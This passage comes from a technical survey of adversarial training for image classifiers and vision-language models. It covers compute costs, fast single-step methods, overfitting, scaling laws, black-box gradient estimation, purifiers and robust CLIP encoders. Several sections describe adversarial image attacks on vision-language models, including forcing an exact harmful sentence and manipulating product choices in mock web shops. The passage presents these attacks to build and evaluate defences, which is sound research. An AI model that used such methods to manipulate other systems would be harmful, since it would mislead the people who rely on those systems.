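The rule slightly overstates the compute needed. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, because it calculates derivatives both for the weights and for the signals between layers. An attack step doesn't need the weight derivatives, so it can take a third less compute than a full training step if the code asks only for the pixel derivatives. Ten-step PGD training then takes about 7.7 times as much compute as ordinary training. TRADES takes about 9 times as much because it also processes the clean images. *Adversarial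 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also gives a figure of 9 times for training with a ten-step attack. All these figures apply only if the trainer can backpropagate through the model, since estimating gradients from its outputs takes far more passes.

### Measured times

Actual running times can be above or below the rule's estimate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, trained ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Training for 150 epochs took about 82 minutes on one Nvidia GH200, a data-centre chip, or 33 seconds per epoch. They also trained the same network on images with random noise, which requires no attack, and 90 epochs took 8 minutes, or 5.4 seconds per epoch. The attack therefore made each epoch about 6 times as long, rather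 than the 11 times estimated by the rule. Loading and preparing the images takes the same time with or without an attack, which probably lowers the ratio for a network this small. Their TRADES runs took 3 hours 47 minutes on average for 200 epochs, about twice as long per epoch as PGD training.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a much higher ratio in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*. Person re-identification means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. With a ResNet-50 network, an epoch took 20.7 seconds in ordinary training and 328.5 seconds in adversarial training, about 16 times as long. Over their 120 epochs, training time rises from about 41 minutes to 11 hours. The ratio was between 15 and 17 for both networks and both data sets they timed. The rule predicts a ratio of 9 for the eight-step attack they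 describe. Their attack also does more than PGD on a classifier, which may account for part of the excess. It compares each image with others in the batch and pushes it towards the person it resembles least.

The K+1 rule is therefore good enough for deciding whether a project is feasible, but not for booking machine time. Timing a few dozen batches of each kind of training on the actual hardware gives a safer estimate for booking.

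### What more steps buy on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues measured how much robustness additional compute buys. Their smaller network, a convolutional one called ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million weights, had these accuracies under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255:

| Epochs | Attack steps | Pairs of passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% |
| 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% |
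| 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% |
| 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

The second attack step adds 1.1 percentage points and increases the compute by half. Training six times as long adds another 2 points, and a third step adds 0.7. On a network three times the size, the third step added only 0.14 points. Singh and colleagues concluded that two steps are a good compromise.

Changes that don't involve the attack helped more. With random initial weights and only random cropping of the images, the same network reached 37.6% after 50 epochs. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way raised this to 42.2%. Heavier augmentation, which blends training images together, erases parts of them and distorts their colours and shapes, raised it further to 47.5%. This augmentation depended on the pretrained start, because training with it from random weights failed. The starting network may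 also need to be trained first. Singh's group had changed the first layers of their network, so no published weights fitted exactly, and they had to give it 100 epochs of ordinary training. By the K+1 rule, that adds 100 pairs of passes per image, far fewer than the 750 extra pairs needed to extend adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs.

A trainer can also raise the perturbation budget later instead of retraining from scratch. Singh's group took networks trained at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. The largest reached 33.2% robust accuracy at the higher budget, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier network, which was trained at 8/255 for all of its 110 epochs.

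When the attack has only two steps, the choice of attack can trade clean accuracy for accuracy under attack. Singh's group used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Training with it gave 46.5% accuracy under attack and 71.0% on clean images, compared with 45.4% and 72.8% for plain PGD.

### Free and single-step training

CIFAR-10 researchers usually take more attack steps, so they have more to gain from shortcuts.

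In "free" adversarial training, one backward pass supplies the derivatives for both the weights and the pixels. The trainer runs each batch several times and updates both the weights and the perturbation after each pass. If every batch runs eight times, the trainer goes through the data set an eighth as often, so the total compute is about the same as for ordinary training. The drawbacks are that each attack step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that the network trains on the same few images many times before moving on.

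Another shortcut is to take a single FGSM step from a random starting point within the perturbation budget. Here K is 1, so training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods on equal terms, all implemented in one code base. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs. N-FGSM, GradAlign and NuAT are variants of single-step training.

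| Training | Time | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 s | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| FGSM, random start | 1,902 s | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Free | 1,979 s | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| NuAT | 2,937 s | 81.0% | 50.1% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 7,027 s | 82.4% | 50.5% |

Free training was as robust as plain PGD training in less than a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was 10 points lower. None of the methods in the table needed more than about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. PGD training took longer than single-step training but needed no more memory.

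Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is true for plain PGD. They say they gave every method weight averaging, in which the trainer keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final network, but they list PGD with weight averaging separately, so plain PGD apparently went without it. PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison, and it was more robust than any fast method in the table. It beat NuAT by only 0.4 points, though, and NuAT took 42% as long. A trainer with little compute can reasonably accept that difference, as long as the run doesn't collapse.

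### Catastrophic overfitting

*SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Clean accuracy stays high, so someone who monitors only clean accuracy and training loss will miss the failure.

This happens because the network has learned to defeat one particular attack, a problem close to label leaking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. Here the trigger is the FGSM perturbation.

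*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how far a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. After the collapse, the network had lost almost all of these features. This is consistent with the other account, since a network that can infer the correct class from the perturbation gains little from shared features.

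Researchers have found several ways to prevent the collapse:

- They make the starting point more random. A random start within the budget often suffices. N-FGSM draws the noise from a wider range than the budget, and the trainer doesn't clip the result back. It takes no longer than plain FGSM.
- They start from a good perturbation. FGSM-PGI reuses information from attacks earlier in training, and reached 49.9% under AutoAttack in 2,647 seconds.
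- They keep the loss smooth around each image. GradAlign adds a penalty when the input gradients at two neighbouring points have different directions. The penalty is expensive to compute, which is why GradAlign takes almost as long as PGD.
- They penalise inconsistent answers. NuAT does this by comparing the network's outputs at nearby points.
- They keep the label out of the attack's reach. LIET removes label information during training and reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds, which supports the comparison with label leaking.

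A random start alone does not make FGSM reliable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the robust accuracy of FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM and 0.1 for PGD.

With any method, the trainer should attack some held-out images with PGD after every epoch and save the weights that do best. Pan and Yao did this with 1,000 images and ten PGD steps. Their saved weights probably came from before the collapse, which would explain why plain FGSM scored 37.3% in their table instead of the zero it scored for Mądry and colleagues.

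Even the PGD check can miss a failure. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The AutoAttack figures would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%, in which case one of the three networks had almost no robustness even though it passed the PGD check. It is therefore worth running AutoAttack on the saved weights before relying on them.

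### Robust overfitting

Training with many attack steps can lead to robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on new attacked images gradually declines. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* distinguishes this decline from the sudden collapse of single-step training, but links both to the loss of features shared across classes.

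Because of robust overfitting, training for more epochs can produce a worse network. The protection that takes the least compute is again to save the best weights during training. Singh and colleagues chose theirs by attacking 4,000 images that they used for neither training nor final testing. Choosing on the test images would inflate the reported score, because the best of many saved networks scores highest partly by luck. A one-step attack was enough to choose weights for small networks, but the candidates for larger networks scored so similarly that the group switched to a ten-step attack.

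Weight averaging may help too, but the evidence is mixed. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3, with almost no effect on training time. Singh's group saw little or no effect on robustness. They used heavy augmentation and trained on ImageNet, which has over a million training images compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000, so their networks may have overfit less. That would also explain why training for 300 epochs still helped them.

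### More data and the scaling laws

Robust overfitting suggests that the networks have too few training images for their capacity. Researchers therefore train an image generator on CIFAR-10 and use it to produce millions of new labelled images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their best network.

The quality of the images matters as well as the number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. Bartoldson's group used generators with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results. With the terms rearranged, it is:

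L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵈ

L is the loss on test images, a mix of clean and attacked loss. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the group estimated from their experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data set grows. The third doesn't shrink with either, so it sets a minimum loss that only better images can lower. With perfect images, the FID is zero and the minimum loss is E.

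The group also worked out how to divide additional compute between network and data. With the worst images, a trainer who has ten times as much compute should make the network about 5.4 times as large and the data set 1.9 times as large. With good images, the best split is about 3.6 times for the network and 2.7 times for the data. Poor images help less, so it makes sense to use less of the compute on them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also notes that low-quality synthetic data limits what scaling can achieve.

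By following these rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% less training compute. Their largest run reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous best, and 93.7% on clean images. That run took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications).

Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In a small study, the group showed volunteers images that had fooled its best network, and estimated from the answers that people would also score about 90% on attacked images. People miss the rest because AutoAttack changes about 10% of the images so much that the original label no longer fits. For example, a picture of a horse may stop looking like a horse. No classifier should therefore be expected to score 100%.

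Reaching human-level robustness by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the study's largest run. By the study's estimate, this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond any experiment and assumes that the training method stays the same. It is safer to conclude that each additional point of robustness takes much more compute than the last, so better methods are more promising than larger compute budgets.

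Pan and Yao warn that when a synthetic dataset is very large, the distinction between training and test images starts to become unclear, which may make robustness scores too optimistic. They therefore banned synthetic data from their benchmark. This makes their scores a fairer guide to the training methods, but not to the best result a trainer could get.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would have scored after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The last column gives the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust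 model in each category.

| Data and budget | Models | Average loss | Loss, exact matches only | Most robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

About half of the comparisons use a similar network because nobody has published the exact network's accuracy after ordinary training. This clearly changes the result on CIFAR-100, where the 14-point loss from exact matches is the better estimate, although it comes from only ten models. On ImageNet, every match is exact.

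Another weakness of the comparison is that it probably understates the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. About a quarter of the robust models there had additional training data, while many of the ordinary scores come from the papers that introduced the network designs. Ordinary networks would probably have gained from more data too.

Singh's group provided a cleaner check by testing the same networks before and after adversarial training. Their seven networks with modified first layers averaged 81.0% accuracy on clean ImageNet images after ordinary training and about 73.4% after adversarial training. That loss of 7.6 points is close to Bunzel's average of 8.5.

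The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Ordinary networks of similar design score 95% to 96% on clean images, but a user who doesn't need robustness can choose any design, and the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%. Out of 1,000 clean images, the robust model gets 64 wrong and the best ordinary one gets 5 wrong. Whether the robust model's extra errors are acceptable depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

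These records may be out of date. When Bunzel published his comparison in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench was from 2024. The leaderboard includes only submitted results, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

Trainers have some control over the loss of clean accuracy. They can lower β in TRADES, use a smaller perturbation budget or take fewer attack steps, though this usually makes the model somewhat less robust. They can also combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which does this, came closer to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier than any other model in the main CIFAR-10 category, but was still 4.3 points below it. It also requires running two networks for every image.

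Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid that by combining the networks during training. They train one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, periodically average the weights, and continue training both copies from the average. The result is a single network, and they report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than other methods. The clean copy adds only one pair of passes per batch, so training takes about K+2 times as much compute as ordinary training instead of K+1.

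## Getting gradients, and what to do without access to the model

Every attack step in the training loop uses the input gradient. Backpropagation computes this gradient exactly but requires access to the model's internals.

### What backpropagation needs

A network with K layers turns the image x into h₁, then h₁ into h₂, and so on up to h_K, from which the loss follows. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product with one factor for each layer:

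∂L/∂x = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ · ∂L/∂h_K

J_k is the matrix of derivatives of layer k's outputs with respect to its inputs, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies ReLU, J_k is W with zeros in the rows of units that output zero.

A toy network with a single pixel shows which factors are multiplied to get the input gradient. If x = 0.5, the first layer computes 2x − 0.4 = 0.6, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The second layer multiplies this by 3, which gives a margin of 1.8 and a logistic loss of 0.153. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.142, so the input gradient is −0.142 × 3 × 1 × 2 = −0.85, and darkening the pixel raises the loss. The 3 and the 2 are weights, and the 1 is the ReLU's derivative when the unit is on. At x = 0.1 the unit would be off, and the gradient would be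 zero.

The trainer therefore needs the weights, the activations from the forward pass (every layer's outputs, which the software must keep in memory) and a differentiable path from the loss back to the pixels. Rounding breaks that path because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the computed gradient is zero even though adversarial examples still exist. A customer who sends the toy image to a closed service sees only the final probability, 86%, and cannot recover any of the factors from it.

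### Computing gradients and changing weights

Adversarial training requires gradients to make the attacks and permission to change the weights. People often run these two needs together, but some trainers have one without the other:

| Position | Input gradients | Weights | What the trainer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, or user of an open model | Yes | Can change them | Run the full loop |
| User of an open model that must stay as it is | Yes | Frozen | Train a filter by backpropagating through the model |
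| Customer of a service that fine-tunes on uploaded images | No | Only the service changes them | Upload images attacked on another model |
| Customer of a closed model | No | Frozen | Put something around the model |

Customers of a closed model, unlike its owner, cannot compute its gradients directly or change its weights. Even if they estimate the gradients well enough to attack the model, they cannot retrain it to resist the attack.

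### Perturbations from surrogate models

A trainer can make the attacked images using surrogate models and then train the target model on them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They had full access to their models but wanted to fix a fault in one-step training.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's team had trained on one-step attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/256, the network classified 73.4% of images correctly when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only 63.7% when it used gradients from an ordinary Inception v4. A model's own gradients should give the more damaging attack, but here they were misleading because the loss bent sharply around each image, a problem called gradient masking. When the attacker first took a random step of half the budget and computed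 the gradient from there, accuracy fell to 35.2%.

Ensemble adversarial training adds several ordinary, already trained networks whose weights never change. For each batch, the trainer picks at random either the network in training or one of these surrogates, and makes the attacked images on it. The network in training cannot weaken attacks that come from another network's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues attacked half of the images in each batch, with a single step. They then tested the results on attacks from three other networks that had played no part in training. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging of these transferred attacks:

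| Network and training | Clean | One step, own gradients | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, two surrogates | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, three surrogates | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
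| Inception ResNet v2, two surrogates | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The surrogates raised accuracy under transferred attacks by about 7 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third surrogate hardly helped against transferred attacks, and it made the network much weaker against attacks built from its own gradients, because fewer of the attacks used in training were of that kind. None of the ensemble networks resisted white-box attacks with many steps. Their error rates under those attacks were about the same as those of the one-step network, whose accuracy had been 3.0% at half this budget.

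The method can also save compute, because the surrogates don't change and a trainer can compute their perturbations once and store them. With two surrogates, only every third batch then needs a fresh attack. But the Inception v3 networks took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the one-step version, partly because of smaller batches.

The Inception ResNet network suits defense against attackers who cannot see the model. In a 2017 competition with that restriction, it placed first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on attacked images. A customer who can only upload images for fine-tuning would get weaker protection than these figures indicate, because every ensemble network in the table also trained on attacks made from its own gradients, which that customer cannot compute.

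### Why robust surrogates transfer better

The choice of surrogate matters more than the 2017 experiments could show. In December 2025, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reported that adversarially trained networks produce perturbations that transfer better than those from ordinary ones. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures with "free" adversarial training and took ordinary versions of the same architectures for comparison. For the transfer test they attacked 2,000 images on four small surrogates of each kind and gave the results to eight larger targets of each kind. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

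| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Tramèr's team found that an adversarially trained network was a worse surrogate than an ordinary one. One-step attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3 made an ordinary Inception v4 misclassify 39.2% of images, compared with 31.1% for the same attack computed on an adversarially trained Inception v3. Gradient masking probably explains the difference, since a network with misleading gradients makes a poor surrogate. Free adversarial training, by contrast, seems to leave the gradients usable.

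Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on features that other networks also use. For a picture of an ostrich, their robust network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one to feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the bird's shape should therefore fool more networks than an attack on textures that one network relies on. This is plausible, but a few pictures are weak evidence for it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports the general point with measurements showing that robust classifiers are sensitive to similar perturbations and that attacks transfer more easily among them.

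The 13.2% comes from transferred attacks with a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 the networks had trained with, so it doesn't show that robust models are easy to fool within their training budget. A direct PGD attack with only 5/255 already reduced all 36 robust networks to below 13%. The experiment does show that a transfer test using only ordinary surrogates can overstate how well a robust model resists attacks, by 35 points in this case. It also suggests that ensemble training would work better with robust surrogates, though it did not test this.

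### Estimating the gradient from queries

Someone who can only submit images to a model can still estimate the gradient of the loss using central differences. For each pixel value, they measure the loss with the value raised by a small amount μ and again with it lowered by μ, then divide the difference by 2μ. This takes two queries per value, so one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, takes 301,056 queries. A ten-step attack on one image takes about 3 million queries, or more than eight hours at 100 queries a second. The service must also return probabilities. Tramèr's team pointed out that the method fails if the service returns only the top label, because a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the label.

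Random directions reduce the number of queries. The trainer changes all the values at once along a random direction u of length 1, and measures how much the loss changes. With q such directions, the estimate for an image with d values is:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ (d/μ) · [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)] · uᵢ

This takes q + 1 queries. The factor d is necessary because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. For small μ the estimate is correct on average, but each estimate contains noise about √(d/q) times as long as the gradient. With 1,000 directions on the 224 by 224 image, the noise is about 12 times as long. Halving it takes four times as many queries. Reducing it to the length of the gradient takes about 150,000 queries, which is still half as many as central differences need.

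Attackers can tolerate noisy gradient estimates, because they need only one success on one image and the noise partly averages out over many small steps. According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, query-based attacks can be as effective as white-box ones. A trainer, however, has to estimate gradients for every image in every epoch.

Zhang and colleagues measured how the noise affects a defence. They left a CIFAR-10 classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser, a small network that cleans each image before the classifier receives it. In use, the system adds different random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy, and returns the classifier's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than a certain ℓ2 length can change it. Certified accuracy is the share of images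 with both a correct answer and this guarantee. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, explains that the denoiser is necessary because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images.

This method trains on random noise rather than adversarial examples, but the trainer also has to estimate the classifier's input gradient. Each update to the denoiser multiplies that estimate by the denoiser's derivatives, which the trainer can compute. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, an estimate from 192 random directions has an error whose norm is about four times the gradient's.

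The remedy was to estimate fewer numbers. Zhang's team trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which the encoder compresses an image to 192 numbers and the decoder expands them back into an image. They then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the black box, which now had 192 inputs instead of 3,072. With 193 queries, they could measure the slope for each input separately. The last column is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is equivalent to shifting every value by about 2.3/255:

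| Source of gradients | Autoencoder | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | No | 71.8% | 30.2% |
| 192 random directions | No | 44.8% | 5.1% |
| 192 random directions | Yes | 63.1% | 27.8% |
| 192 inputs, one at a time | Yes | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Backpropagation | Yes | 76.0% | 38.5% |

The method without model access beat the original method with full access. However, the autoencoder also helps when true gradients are available, so the last two rows give a fairer comparison. Between them, lack of access reduced certified accuracy by only 3 points.

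Training with queries instead of backpropagation was much slower. An epoch took about 29 minutes instead of 1, so 600 epochs would take 12 days instead of 10 hours. With 50,000 training images and 193 queries per image in each epoch, the full run needs about 5.8 billion queries. At a hundredth of a cent per query, that would cost about $580,000 for a classifier of very small images.

Larger images are harder to compress. Compressing them to fewer numbers reduces the number of queries but loses detail that the classifier needs. On STL-10, the team compressed each 96-by-96-pixel image to 576 numbers. Clean accuracy was 45.7% and certified accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 54.3% and 34.9% when the same system trained with true gradients.

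### A purifier in front of the model

A purifier is a network, such as the denoiser above, meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. If the model is open but frozen, the trainer can train the purifier by backpropagating through the model, which is much more efficient than training it with queries.

A badly trained purifier can make a network less accurate under attack. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) started with a CIFAR-10 network already trained with TRADES, which scored 44.1% under AutoAttack. When they put each of three existing purifiers in front of it and let the attacker compute gradients through both networks, accuracy fell to between 16.4% and 18.5%.

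The purifiers' training images had been perturbed to attack the classifier alone, so none targeted the purifiers themselves. A purifier is also a neural network, and an attacker can make it distort an image further. In one measurement, the attacked images were an average distance of 7.5 from the originals before purification and 18.7 after.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ran PGD through the purifier and the classifier together, and updated only the purifier. This is ordinary adversarial training of a longer network, with the classifier part frozen. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.3%, so the new purifier avoided the harm but was still slightly worse than no purifier. It also worked without retraining in front of three other robust networks, though it lowered their accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

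These results are only mildly encouraging for someone with a closed model, who would have to train the purifier on a surrogate and hope that it also works on the closed model. All the targets had the same ResNet-18 design and were already robust, so the experiment does not show how well the purifier would protect an ordinary model of unknown design.

Another option is a purifier that needs no access to the target model. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion purifier adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove both. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put such purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and tested it on 126 photographs with questions about the writing in them. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255,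 accuracy was 22.8% without a purifier and 87.6% with one.

The attackers in that test knew the model but not the purifier. Lin and colleagues also tested attackers who knew both, on mock web shops where the model had to pick the right one of five products. Here the attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255, which is easy to see:

| Defence | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
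|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |

The numbers in the right-hand column could fall further under a better attack, especially for the purifiers, which are hard to attack efficiently because they add fresh random noise. Keeping the purifier secret offers little protection. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes attacks that were built using one surrogate purifier and also work against purifiers with different designs.

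The purifier lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 points in the web shops, or 5.3 with more noise, and by 4 on the photographs. One pass over a photograph took 1.4 seconds on a data-centre chip, so the best setting, a majority vote over 20 passes, took 28 seconds per question. Lin's team cut each image into overlapping tiles to keep its full resolution. Shrinking the whole image to the diffusion model's 256 by 256 pixels instead lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, because small writing became unreadable.

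### Training only the image encoder

Getting gradients for a vision-language model takes less compute if part of the model is open. Most of these models contain an image encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. A small connecting layer passes the embedding to a language model, which writes the answer. The attacker's pixels enter the model only through the encoder.

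The encoder also holds only a small share of a vision language model's weights, between 1.6% and 18% in the four open models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026). They backpropagated through the encoder alone and pushed the image's embedding away from its original value. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, at least 93% of attacks changed what each model said the picture showed. Attempts to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen picture succeeded only 2% to 41% of the time. A defender can also generate adversarial images for training by backpropagating through the encoder alone.

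Many vision-language models use the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and a matching text get similar embeddings. TeCoA, the first method for making this encoder robust, runs adversarial training on ImageNet with the class names as text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that training on one fixed list of names can distort the embeddings of everything else. They also note that TeCoA's loss depends only on the direction of the embedding, while the language model uses its length as well.

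Their own method, FARE, uses no labels and no text:

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original, and z is the attacked version of the clean image x. PGD searches for the z whose embedding under φ is furthest from the original encoder's embedding of x, and training then moves that embedding back toward the original. If the loss is small, clean images also keep nearly the same embeddings, so the new encoder can be used in the existing model without retraining the language side. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that an image's similarity to any text changes by at most 2/‖φ_orig(x)‖ times the distance between its old and new embeddings.

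They trained for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps, which took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. They then put the encoder into LLaVA, an open vision-language model with a 7-billion-weight language model. The table gives its accuracy on general questions about pictures (VQAv2) and on questions about writing in pictures (TextVQA):

| Encoder, training budget | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 at 4/255 | TextVQA clean | TextVQA at 4/255 |
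|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

FARE was about as robust as TeCoA and lost much less accuracy on clean images, but it still answered fewer than a third of general questions correctly under attack. The training protected much better against attacks that tried to force an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. These attacks succeeded on all 150 attempts against the original encoder and on none against the encoders trained at 4/255, even with 10,000 attack steps.

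Clean accuracy fell more on some data sets than on others. When the encoder classified pictures by itself, FARE at 4/255 lowered its average accuracy over 13 data sets other than ImageNet from 73.1% to 61.1%, and its accuracy on satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. A user with unusual pictures should test the new encoder on them before switching.

Perturbations made on models with the original encoder did not transfer to models with a FARE encoder, whose caption scores stayed close to normal. But the test used only ordinary surrogate models, which made it an easy one in light of the later finding by Awad's team. An attacker could instead download the published FARE encoder and use it as the surrogate.

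Later work has mostly tried to use text again without making training as narrow as TeCoA's. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) both guide the training attacks with richer text than class names. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines FARE's loss with one that keeps an attacked picture closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. The captions helped only a little. When both methods were trained on the same captioned photographs, LLaVA's average accuracy over four sets of questions was 24.5% under attack at 4/255, compared with 23.6% for FARE, and its clean accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 48.1%.

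Training more of the model than the image encoder doesn't seem to help. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested unfreezing CLIP's text encoder as well, and then all the remaining parts. Both versions did significantly worse than training the image encoder alone, probably because the attacks don't alter the text, so training the text encoder only distorts it.

All of these methods need an open encoder and a model whose encoder the user can replace, so customers of closed services can't use them. Some newer vision-language models adjust the encoder during training. For these, Schlarmann's team suggests running FARE on the adjusted encoder afterwards, since the original CLIP weights would no longer fit. The methods also protect only against small pixel changes. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which covered classification, segmentation and question answering on naturally difficult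 pictures, robust CLIP encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

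## Checking which kinds of noise the model has learned to resist

Robust accuracy combines all perturbations within the budget, coarse and fine, into one score, so it does not show which kinds of noise a model resists. Two statements about fine detail are easy to confuse:

- The model resists high-frequency noise, so fine-grained changes rarely alter its answer. Researchers have often found this in adversarially trained models.
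- The model relies on high-frequency features, so it uses fine detail to recognise objects. Researchers usually find the reverse: adversarial training makes a model use fine detail less.

A model that ignores fine detail is hard to fool by changing that detail, so models that resist fine noise also tend to rely little on fine detail. We can't infer from either property how well a model resists coarse changes, and the evidence on that conflicts.

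### Why training may shift a model towards coarse structure

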